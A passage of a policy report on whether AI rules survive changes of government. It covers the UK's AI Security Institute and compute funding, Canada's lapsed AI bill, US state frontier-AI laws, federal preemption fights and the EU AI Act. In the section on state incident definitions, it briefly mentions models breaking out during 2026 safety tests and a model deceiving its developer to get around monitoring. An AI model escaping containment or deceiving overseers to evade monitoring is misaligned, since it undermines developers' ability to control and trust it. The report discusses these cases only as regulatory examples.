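South Korea's new president came from the party that controlled the Assembly when it passed the AI Basic Act, while Trump had campaigned in 2024 against Biden's AI order. Three other handovers help show whether what happened in the United States in 2025 was typical: from Rishi Sunak to Keir Starmer in Britain in July 2024, from Justin Trudeau to Mark Carney in Canada in March 2025, and from Trump to Biden in January 2021. These successors didn't repeal any AI laws or revoke any AI orders, but they also hadn't inherited any binding rule that cost AI companies much.

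### Britain's institute

Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce it had given £100 million. No statute protected the institute, so Starmer could have closed it without asking Parliament. His Labour government kept it and continued to fund it after renaming it in February 2025. By 2026 it had far more money than its American counterpart.

The testing also continued. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that the institute had more than a hundred technical experts. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that they were evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government.

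After becoming prime minister in July 2026, Andy Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created in 2023, and transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute's job did not obviously change. Burnham also set up an AI taskforce in his own office and gave Narayan a seat in the cabinet.

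Dunlop criticised the department's abolition in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, published by the Institute for Government, a think tank. Reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new IT, pay rises and lost productivity, and the AI minister now works across two departments, neither of which runs the government's digital service. Dunlop is mainly concerned with the department as a whole, and it is too early to say whether the move has slowed the AI Security Institute. The institute's website still listed it under the abolished department on 30 November, when its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

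### The computing money

Labour reversed one of Sunak's AI policies. On 2 August 2024, four weeks after Starmer took office, Alliance News' *UK government cuts GBP1.3 billion of UK tech and AI funding* (2024) reported that the government had shelved an £800 million exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million of extra money for the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to powerful computers. An exascale supercomputer can do at least a billion billion calculations per second.

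| | Conservative plan | August 2024 | June 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh supercomputer | £800 million | Cancelled | Up to £750 million | Building under way; service due in early 2028 |
| AI Research Resource, money already in place | £300 million | Kept | Kept | Two supercomputers in use |
| AI Research Resource, further money | £500 million | Cancelled | £1 billion to expand AI computing | Expansion planned to 2030 |

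The two parties disagreed about whether the plans Labour cancelled had ever been funded. The department told the BBC that the Conservatives had promised the money but never allocated it in the department's budget (*Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*). Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place", as Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reports. The university had nevertheless spent £31 million on a building for it. Andrew Griffith, for the Conservatives, replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. This doesn't really answer Kyle, since one year's underspend would not necessarily cover a £1.3 billion commitment.

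Labour cut the projects' funding to save money, not because they were about AI. Ministers kept the £300 million that the previous government had already budgeted and distributed, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. The same programme lost the money that had been announced but not budgeted.

Ten months later the government reversed its decision. The UK government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*, dated 11 June 2025, announced up to £750 million for Edinburgh, two days after Starmer had promised an extra £1 billion to increase Britain's AI computing power twentyfold. The two sums together exceed the £1.3 billion that Labour had cancelled. Edinburgh may still get a less powerful machine than the one it lost. The university had expected the original to be 50 times faster than any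 computer then in Britain, but the government left the new one's size undecided until it had considered value for money.

The project was still delayed after its funding was restored. The Edinburgh computing centre EPCC (2026) reported that officials began looking for a supplier at the end of July 2026 and expected to choose one in early 2027. Britain's research funding agency decided to close the existing national supercomputer in November 2026, more than a year before its replacement is due. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, called this inexplicable. The early closure contributed to the gap between the two machines, and the cancellation probably did too. Parsons saw one benefit in the wait, which gave researchers time to adapt their software to the kind of chips the new machine will use.

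The part of the AI Research Resource that Labour kept has done well. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, describes an evaluation of the resource's two machines, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol, by the consultancy London Economics. Researchers at 43 British universities had used them for 414 projects, and about two-fifths of users said the machines had led to new products, services or other innovations. Users may overstate the value of something they receive free, and some would otherwise have found other computers. London Economics also warned that demand was beginning to exceed capacity, which makes the ten-month pause in funding look more harmful than it did in 2024.

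Burnham has continued with both projects. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor who confirmed the Edinburgh funding, left the government when he took office, according to Xinhua's *Andy Burnham takes office as British PM, unveils new cabinet* (2026). The search for a supplier began within two weeks of her departure, and in September Narayan visited the site to sign the last beam of the building's frame (EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026)).

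### Labour's unwritten bill

Sunak had relied on existing regulators and voluntary agreements with developers, so Starmer had no AI statute to repeal. Labour promised one, but *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) describes how that promise weakened. The party's 2024 manifesto pledged "binding regulation" on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's planned laws, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

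They never introduced a bill. In January 2026 Narayan declined to give a timetable in a written answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 left the bill out. It included a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new technologies, including AI, in controlled conditions, according to DLA Piper's *UK* (2026), a law firm's summary. Four days before Starmer left office, a minister was asked about AI legislation in the House of Lords and pointed to the growth bill and the institute, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

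Under Burnham, ministers have talked much more about the dangers of AI but have not revived the promise. In September 2026 the government refused to support a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligent AI, though it was exploring narrower national security measures (Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Narayan then said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks being sued by the copyright owners, but the law does not forbid training itself.

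On 12 October, however, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government said it would consider using an existing cybersecurity bill to deal with some AI risks, including how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses. This would mainly protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, whereas the manifesto had promised rules for AI developers. At the end of November, nearly two and a half years after the manifesto pledge, Burnham warned that AI could outpace human control (ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). He proposed four principles, including human control and independent verification, but Khan (2026) pointed out in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that he did not commit to new laws.

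### Canada's bill and institute

Canada got further with its bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which Trudeau's government introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. Bill C-27 would also have rewritten the country's privacy law for businesses. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and bias, monitor the safeguards, publish a plain description of each system, and tell the minister if one caused serious harm. For the worst offences, courts could have fined a company up to C$25 million or 5 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

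The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. Critics objected to this and to how little the government had consulted before drafting the bill. In autumn 2023 the minister responsible, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed extensive amendments, including duties for general-purpose systems such as the models behind ChatGPT. A House of Commons committee began voting on individual clauses in 2024 but stalled on the privacy part. On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued. This ended the session, and the bill lapsed two and a half years after it was introduced.

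Carney therefore did not have to decide whether to repeal it. He could have reintroduced the bill after winning the April 2025 election, but his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government would re-examine the idea. Solomon wanted less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits. That September he appointed a task force to advise on a new national AI strategy. Canada ended 2025 without a general AI law. It instead had a voluntary code for advanced generative AI from September 2023, a directive on automated decisions within the federal government, and older laws on privacy, consumer protection and human rights.

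The Canadian AI Safety Institute came through a change of prime minister much more easily. The 2024 federal budget gave it C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, which was even less than its American counterpart received. Trudeau's government launched it that November, eight weeks before he resigned. It stayed open under Carney, and in July 2025 it joined the British institute in funding research on how to keep AI systems under human control.

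The same budget set aside C$5.1 million for a commissioner's office to enforce the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The institute could start work as soon as it had money and staff, but the commissioner also needed Parliament to pass the bill. Carney's support for the institute is only weak evidence that AI measures survive a change of government, because he came from Trudeau's party and the institute was cheap and placed no duties on anyone.

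### The United States in 2021

Biden, by contrast, had run against the president he replaced, and he revoked many of Trump's orders. On his first day he cancelled six on regulation, including one that required agencies to eliminate two rules for every new one. But he left Trump's two main orders on AI in place.

Trump signed Executive Order 13859 in February 2019. It directed agencies to prioritise AI research in their budgets, make more federal data and computing power available to researchers, and train workers. It also required NIST to plan for technical standards and OMB to advise agencies on how to regulate AI. Executive Order 13960, signed in December 2020, seven weeks before Biden's inauguration, covered the government's own use of AI outside defence and national security. It set nine principles, including that systems should be lawful, reliable, secure and understandable. It also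 required agencies to list their uses of AI every year.

A hostile successor had little to gain by revoking either order. The orders gave instructions only to federal agencies, so no company was pressing for relief. Biden, too, wanted more research and a more careful government. He could also build on the orders. When he created chief AI officers in 2023, he gave them responsibilities that Trump's 2020 order had already assigned to agency officials.

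The measure a Democratic administration was most likely to object to was OMB's November 2020 guidance, which warned agencies against regulation that would needlessly hold back AI. Agencies had until May 2021 to publish plans for following it, but few did, so Biden did not need to revoke it. Agencies were also slow to start producing yearly lists of their AI uses, but Congress made the lists a legal requirement in December 2022.

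Congress had given other work a firmer legal basis just before Biden took office. It passed the National AI Initiative Act as part of the annual defence bill, which became law on 1 January 2021 after both houses overrode Trump's veto. He had vetoed the bill over other matters, such as legal protection for social media companies and the names of military bases. The Act created a White House office to coordinate AI research, supported a network of research institutes, told NIST to develop a framework for managing AI risks and set up a task force to plan a national research resource.

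Biden's officials carried all of this out. The last two instructions led to the AI Risk Management Framework and the National AI Research Resource, both of which Trump kept in 2025. So some of the policies Trump appeared to keep from Biden had begun in Trump's own first term, with votes from both parties.

### The three handovers compared

| Measure | Legal form | Cost to industry | Partisan conflict | Outcome |
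|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Government unit without a statute | Low; companies cooperate voluntarily | Low | Kept |
| British computing funds | Partly budgeted, partly only announced | None | About public finances, not AI | £1.3 billion cancelled; larger sums promised ten months later |
| British frontier bill | Manifesto promise | Potentially high for a few developers | Low | Never introduced |
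| Canadian AI bill | Bill before Parliament | Potentially high | Moderate | Died in January 2025 |
| Canadian institute | Government body funded through the budget | Low | Low | Kept |
| Trump's orders of 2019 and 2020 | Executive orders | Almost none | Low | Kept, but agencies carried them out unevenly |
| National AI Initiative Act | Statute | Almost none | Low | Kept |

In these cases, delay killed Canada's bill and has so far kept Britain from producing one, while no successor repealed anything. The two reporting rules that Biden's Commerce Department had proposed were lost in much the same way in 2025, because officials had not finished them when he left office. But the comparison makes repeal look rarer than it might otherwise be, since a government cannot repeal a bill that never passed. Companies' objections may be partly why bills take so long.

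The American handovers of 2021 and 2025 are the most useful to compare. In both, a president from the other party inherited executive orders on AI that he could revoke in a day. Biden left Trump's orders in place, but Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110, so the ease of revoking an order cannot by itself explain the revocation. Unlike Trump's earlier orders, Order 14110 had placed a duty on developers and become a campaign issue. Either difference could have been decisive, and two handovers are too few to separate their effects.

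Trump's formal revocation in 2025 was thus unusual among these cases. The American, British and Canadian institutes all outlasted the leaders who founded them. These handovers cannot show whether a costly, binding rule on AI developers would survive a hostile successor, because neither Britain nor Canada ever put one into force and Trump's first-term measures did not include one.

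## Can state, foreign or international rules make up for a national reversal?

A president can revoke federal measures but not the laws of California or the European Union. When a national government loses interest in AI rules, their supporters can turn to another government or body able to make them. They did this with some success after Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Within eighteen months, three American states had passed laws on frontier developers, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

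### California and New York

California acted first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden had used. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliated companies' revenue.

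The law deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover bias, privacy or jobs.

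Developers have these main duties:

- Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and respond to incidents. They must also follow it.
- Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model, covering its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
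- Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.
- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.
- Developers may not punish safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

Only California's attorney general can sue for a fine, which may not exceed $1 million per violation, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish reports and disclose incidents, but the section on fines does not cover them.

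The legislature let each company write its own framework and choose its own thresholds instead of setting a standard for how safe a model must be, so a careless company could write an undemanding framework. But a large developer that ignores its framework now breaks the law, whereas the voluntary commitments companies made to Biden were not legally binding.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally quite different from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she had already agreed changes with the legislature that brought the Act into line with California's law. She signed them on 27 March 2026. The amended text, published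 by the New York State Senate, uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's law.

New York's version is stricter in a few respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and fines rise to $3 million for later violations. The state's financial regulator can write further rules, and large developers must file disclosure statements and pay towards the cost of supervising them, according to a summary on BillTrack50. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

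Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that copies much of the other two. It is the first to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits do not start until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively set a national standard, because developers will offer the same advanced models there as everywhere else. This is plausible because training a separate frontier model for Illinois would make no commercial sense, but it is largely a prediction, since only California's law was in force in 2026. California's legislators also acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already voluntarily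 adopted and published the kind of frameworks the law requires, so for those companies it probably does more to prevent backsliding than to change what they do now.

### What the states can replace

The state laws cover some of what developers reported to the federal government under Order 14110 before Trump ended those reports. The table compares the three laws as they will stand once all are fully in force.

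| Subject | Order 14110 | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to train a large model | Reported to the Commerce Department | No duty to report |
| Large computing clusters | Reported to the Commerce Department | No duty to report |
| Results of safety tests | Sent to the department in confidence | Summaries published with each new model |
| Protection of model weights | Reported to the department | Described in a public framework |
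| Risks from a company's internal use | No separate duty | Summaries sent to California in confidence |
| Serious incidents | No separate duty | Reported within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Independent audits | None | Yearly in Illinois |

The public can learn more from the state laws than it could from the confidential federal reports, but officials learn less, and later. Under Biden's order, the government could know about a model before training began, while California's reports on new models may appear on the day of release.

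The states' definition of an incident also has a large gap. California's law would probably not have required Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to report the break-ins by their models during safety testing in 2026. A loss of control counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

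No state can replace classified testing, because the federal TRAINS taskforce relies on the National Security Agency and the Energy Department's laboratories, and a state has neither. States also cannot run export controls or tell federal agencies how to use AI. California's legislators avoided a conflict over federal use by excluding lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk.

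### Colorado's retreat

A state can also reverse itself. In May 2024, Colorado passed one of the first broad state AI laws, which required companies that build or use "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 after heavy criticism from industry, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

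Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. A magistrate judge granted a joint request to freeze enforcement until the court had ruled on xAI's planned motion for an injunction. Without waiting for that ruling, the legislature passed a replacement by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to LawFuel, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The 2024 law therefore never took effect (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset*, 2026).

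ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists the duty of care and the annual impact assessments as the main losses. Companies will still have to keep records and tell consumers about automated tools that materially influence important decisions, and they can be fined up to $20,000 per violation. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

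Polis had signed the original law too, and Democrats controlled the legislature both times. Colorado's Act therefore failed without any change of government, under pressure from companies, a lawsuit and the approaching deadline. None of the other state laws has yet been through a change of government, even within the same party. Newsom could not run again in 2026, so California will have a new governor in January 2027, the first since SB 53 became law.

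### The campaign against state laws

In 2025, before any of the three frontier laws existed, Republican leaders in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill. They later cut it to five years in a failed compromise. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restrict AI models or automated decisions. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Had it passed, it would probably have blocked SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later.

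Trump then tried to do some of the same by executive order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the order of 11 December 2025, which directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order also set up a Justice Department task force to bring lawsuits and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

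An executive order cannot cancel a state law. A court can strike one down if it violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, but in 2025 there was no federal statute on frontier developers for SB 53 to conflict with. A lawsuit can still succeed without a judgment, as in the Colorado case, where the state gave up most of its law before any judge had decided whether it was valid.

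The next attempt at preemption offered the states something in return. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but only for three years, and it would not affect laws on how people use them. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

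The House draft bill would make large developers do much of what the states require, and in some ways more. Independent auditors would check them every six months, and an incident could count even if no one had been hurt. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation still called preemption a "generational mistake", because states could no longer go further than Congress. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The White House, by contrast, wanted preemption but was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

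Developing a model is also hard to separate from deploying it. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law that requires companies to change how they train or test a model before release. A court could treat this as a law about development, which the draft would displace, or as a law about deployment, which it would not.

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors want one national standard instead of a patchwork, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). PolicyRisk's summary, *FRONTIER Act*, says the bill would bar states from creating new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties for developers concerning catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and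 regulate businesses that use AI. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power none of the three state laws provides.

Congress was slow to act on AI. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### After the November elections

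The Democrats' victory in November changed the bargaining over preemption. From January, they will control investigations, spending talks and legislation in both houses (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. He expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with mandatory testing of the most powerful models and narrower preemption.

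Trump can still veto a federal bill to regulate AI (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). By Hashim's count, Democrats would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, but eleven, plus 29 House Republicans, to override a veto. Hashim thinks Trump might sign such a bill, partly because AI companies are softening their opposition to regulation. That may be right, but it is a guess, and Trump spent 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI at all.

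States will probably keep legislating. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expects more state activity because Democrats also won several governorships. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election, even if Congress adds a federal standard.

A moratorium on state laws without federal rules to replace them now looks unlikely to pass. Congress is more likely to replace the state laws with a federal one. If it replaced the three state laws with duties that the Commerce Department enforces, the next president could choose a commerce secretary who ignores violations, and the states could no longer respond with their own laws. The June draft reduces this risk by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duties. Its three-year limit would also help, since states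 could regulate again afterwards.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to American developers that offer their models in Europe. Since August 2025 they have had to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, guard them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

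They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. This is the closest existing substitute for the Biden administration's requirement to report training plans, though the information goes to the Commission rather than the US government.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. A company with revenue of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, several hundred times the most that California could seek for a single violation. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

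The EU has been less firm about high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The rules for these systems were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the EU has since moved the date to December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now August 2028.

American pressure may have contributed to the postponement. Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders in Paris in February 2025 against excessive regulation, and in August Trump threatened tariffs and chip restrictions against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. But large European companies had also asked for a pause, and the technical standards businesses needed to comply were late. The duties on general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on American developers,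 went ahead on time, though they would have been the obvious ones to postpone if American pressure had been the main cause.

### Do companies follow European rules elsewhere?

European rules can make up for lost American ones only if companies apply them outside Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect. It is strongest when a company cannot easily make a separate product for Europe, or would save little by doing so.

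European rules for frontier models can partly make up for a reversal in the US. A developer usually trains one model for every market, so testing it for weapons knowledge or securing its weights protects Americans as well as Europeans. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out how to comply with the EU AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

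In other cases, companies have treated Europe separately. Meta refused to sign the code. In 2024 it did not license its new image-reading Llama models to companies or individuals based in the EU, and Apple delayed some AI features there. When Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main privacy rights to customers worldwide, but Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe onto American terms.

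Whether companies follow an EU rule outside Europe depends on what the rule requires. They are likely to apply a safety test everywhere because they do it once, before release, but they can easily limit an appeal procedure or a privacy setting to European users. Even for safety tests, it is difficult to say how much of what companies do is due to the EU, because most of the leading developers had published safety frameworks before the duties in the EU's AI Act applied, and California has also required them since January 2026.

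### The limit that Mythos exposed

The European Commission's request for access to Anthropic's Mythos showed how much European AI oversight depends on Washington. The model's hacking abilities concerned European banks and governments as much as American ones, but the Commission needed the US government's permission to get access.

On paper, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to withdraw it from the European market. These powers work against a company that wants to sell in Europe, but they are much weaker when the developer has not released the model there, and they cannot make the US government lift an export control. If a European request conflicted with an American prohibition, the developer would almost certainly obey the US government, because it can prosecute the company's staff and close its laboratories.

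The same problem affects any country that relies on American models. South Korea's AI Basic Act also covers large foreign companies, but its government, like the Commission, could not compel Washington to share a restricted model. The US government could also interfere with the British institute's voluntary arrangements for testing American models. Foreign rules can therefore replace American ones for models that companies are free to export, but Washington is most likely to hold back the models that worry governments most.

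### Networks, treaties and summits

No international body had a binding rule in force for AI developers when Trump took office, so these bodies had less to lose than the states or the EU.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair and nine other members, including Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Its members have tested models together, for example to check whether safeguards work in different languages. The network still operates and the United States is still a member, but Britain now coordinates it. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

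The new name describes the joint tests quite well. The larger loss is that the institutes are no longer expected to help governments align their policies, since the US Commerce Department told the American institute in June 2025 to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation. Members can still agree on how to measure a model's ability to hack, but they are less likely to agree on what governments should require of a model that scores highly.

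The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join the treaty, called the Framework Convention, must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Biden's administration signed it on the first day, as did Britain and the EU. But the treaty binds only countries that also ratify it, and Trump's officials have shown no interest in new international duties on AI.

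The Council of Europe's AI convention can take effect without the United States, because it needs only five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. But negotiators weakened it, partly to keep the United States on board. They let each country choose how to deal with private companies, and they exempted national security. Europe may be left with these concessions even if the United States never joins.

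The AI summits changed most visibly. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. By the Paris summit in February 2025, the French hosts had already moved the emphasis towards investment and public benefit. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. The United States endorsed a general, voluntary declaration in New Delhi a year later, but Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI in his speech there.

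The summits lost a shared account of the danger and the prospect of turning it into common rules. The voluntary commitment made in Seoul fared better, because California's law requires large developers to publish much the same kind of framework. Many of these companies have their headquarters in the state.

### How much safety is there in numbers?

Having several venues protects a policy only if they do not all fail for the same reason. In an invented example, two states and one foreign government have similar laws on frontier models. Each state law has an 80% chance of surviving the next ten years, and the foreign law has a 70% chance.

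If the three are independent, the probability that all of them fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.012, so the probability that at least one survives is 0.988.

Now suppose there is a 0.4 chance that Congress passes a law that voids both state laws and puts nothing in their place. In that case only the foreign law can survive, with probability 0.7. The overall chance that at least one law survives is then 0.6 × 0.988 + 0.4 × 0.7, or about 0.873. The chance that none survives rises from about 1 in 83 to about 1 in 8.

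A supporter with time for one more campaign would probably do better to seek a third state law than a second foreign one, because the state law is more likely to survive on its own.

| Laws in place | At least one survives, no federal threat | At least one survives, 0.4 chance of preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Two state, one foreign | 0.988 | 0.873 |
| Three state, one foreign | 0.998 | 0.879 |
| Two state, two foreign | 0.996 | 0.962 |

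If Congress might preempt state AI laws, a third state law adds almost no protection against a national reversal, because the act that voided the first two would void it too. A second foreign law adds much more, assuming the foreign laws are independent of each other. They would be less independent if the United States made trade threats against several governments at once.

The calculation also counts a law as surviving if it remains in force, regardless of what it achieves. A foreign law that companies apply only to foreign customers therefore counts as a success, even though it does nothing for Americans. If Congress replaced the state laws with equally strict federal duties, the example would count that as a loss even though the public had lost no protection.

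### Conflicting rules

Companies' main complaint about regulation by many governments is that they must obey many sets of rules. Obernolte's co-sponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasted the FRONTIER Act's uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork". A company may have to report the same incident to three states and the European Commission, each with its own forms, deadlines and definitions. Large developers can afford the lawyers, but the cost would be harder on a smaller company that had just crossed a threshold.

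The conflict between rules for frontier models is still fairly mild. The three state laws use the same definition of a frontier model and the same revenue threshold, and New York rewrote its Act largely to match California's. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, and within 24 when lives are in danger, would meet the main deadlines in all three. California's emergency office may accept compliance with an equally strict federal incident rule in place of compliance with the state's rule. California's law, SB 53, expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

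The complaint about differing state laws is stronger for laws on how businesses use AI. These cover far more companies, from banks to landlords, and states have copied one another less in writing them. Colorado alone gave businesses two different laws to prepare for in two years. A single national law would be simpler for businesses, which is a reason for Congress to write one. The 2025 moratorium would have removed the state rules without creating a national law.

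### Who elected them?

The other objection is that relying on state or foreign rules can be undemocratic. About one American in nine lives in California, so if developers follow its law nationwide, most of the people it affects had no vote for the legislators who wrote it. Americans also have no vote for the European Parliament. In 2024 they elected a president who had promised to undo Biden's AI policy, and state and foreign rules can weaken the effect of that choice.

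California's legislators can argue that they were elected too, and that they regulate companies that do business in their state. National voters also have a remedy, since Congress can override state laws if it has the votes. In July 2025, 99 senators from both parties rejected one proposal to do so. That vote is stronger evidence of what the country wants than a president's opposition to state laws.

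The reply only partly works for the EU, because Congress cannot repeal the AI Act. But the Act covers only what companies offer in Europe, and they can choose not to offer a product there, as Meta did when it withheld its Llama models. A developer that then uses the same safety tests in the United States does so by choice, and Congress could prohibit it. Europeans can also make the same objection to the US president, whom they did not elect, for threatening tariffs over laws their own parliament had passed.

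## Why did some measures survive and others not?

Political scientists were measuring how long policies last well before governments had AI policies. Their findings on what usually happens to inherited policies make it easier to see what was unusual about the AI cases.

### How often governments undo inherited policy

American presidents leave most inherited executive orders alone. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) studied orders from 1937 to 2013 using survival analysis, a statistical method that here estimates how an order's risk of ending changes with time and circumstances. She found that orders lasted longer if presidents had signed them while in conflict with Congress. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she attributes this to the higher quality of these orders and the broader agreement behind them.

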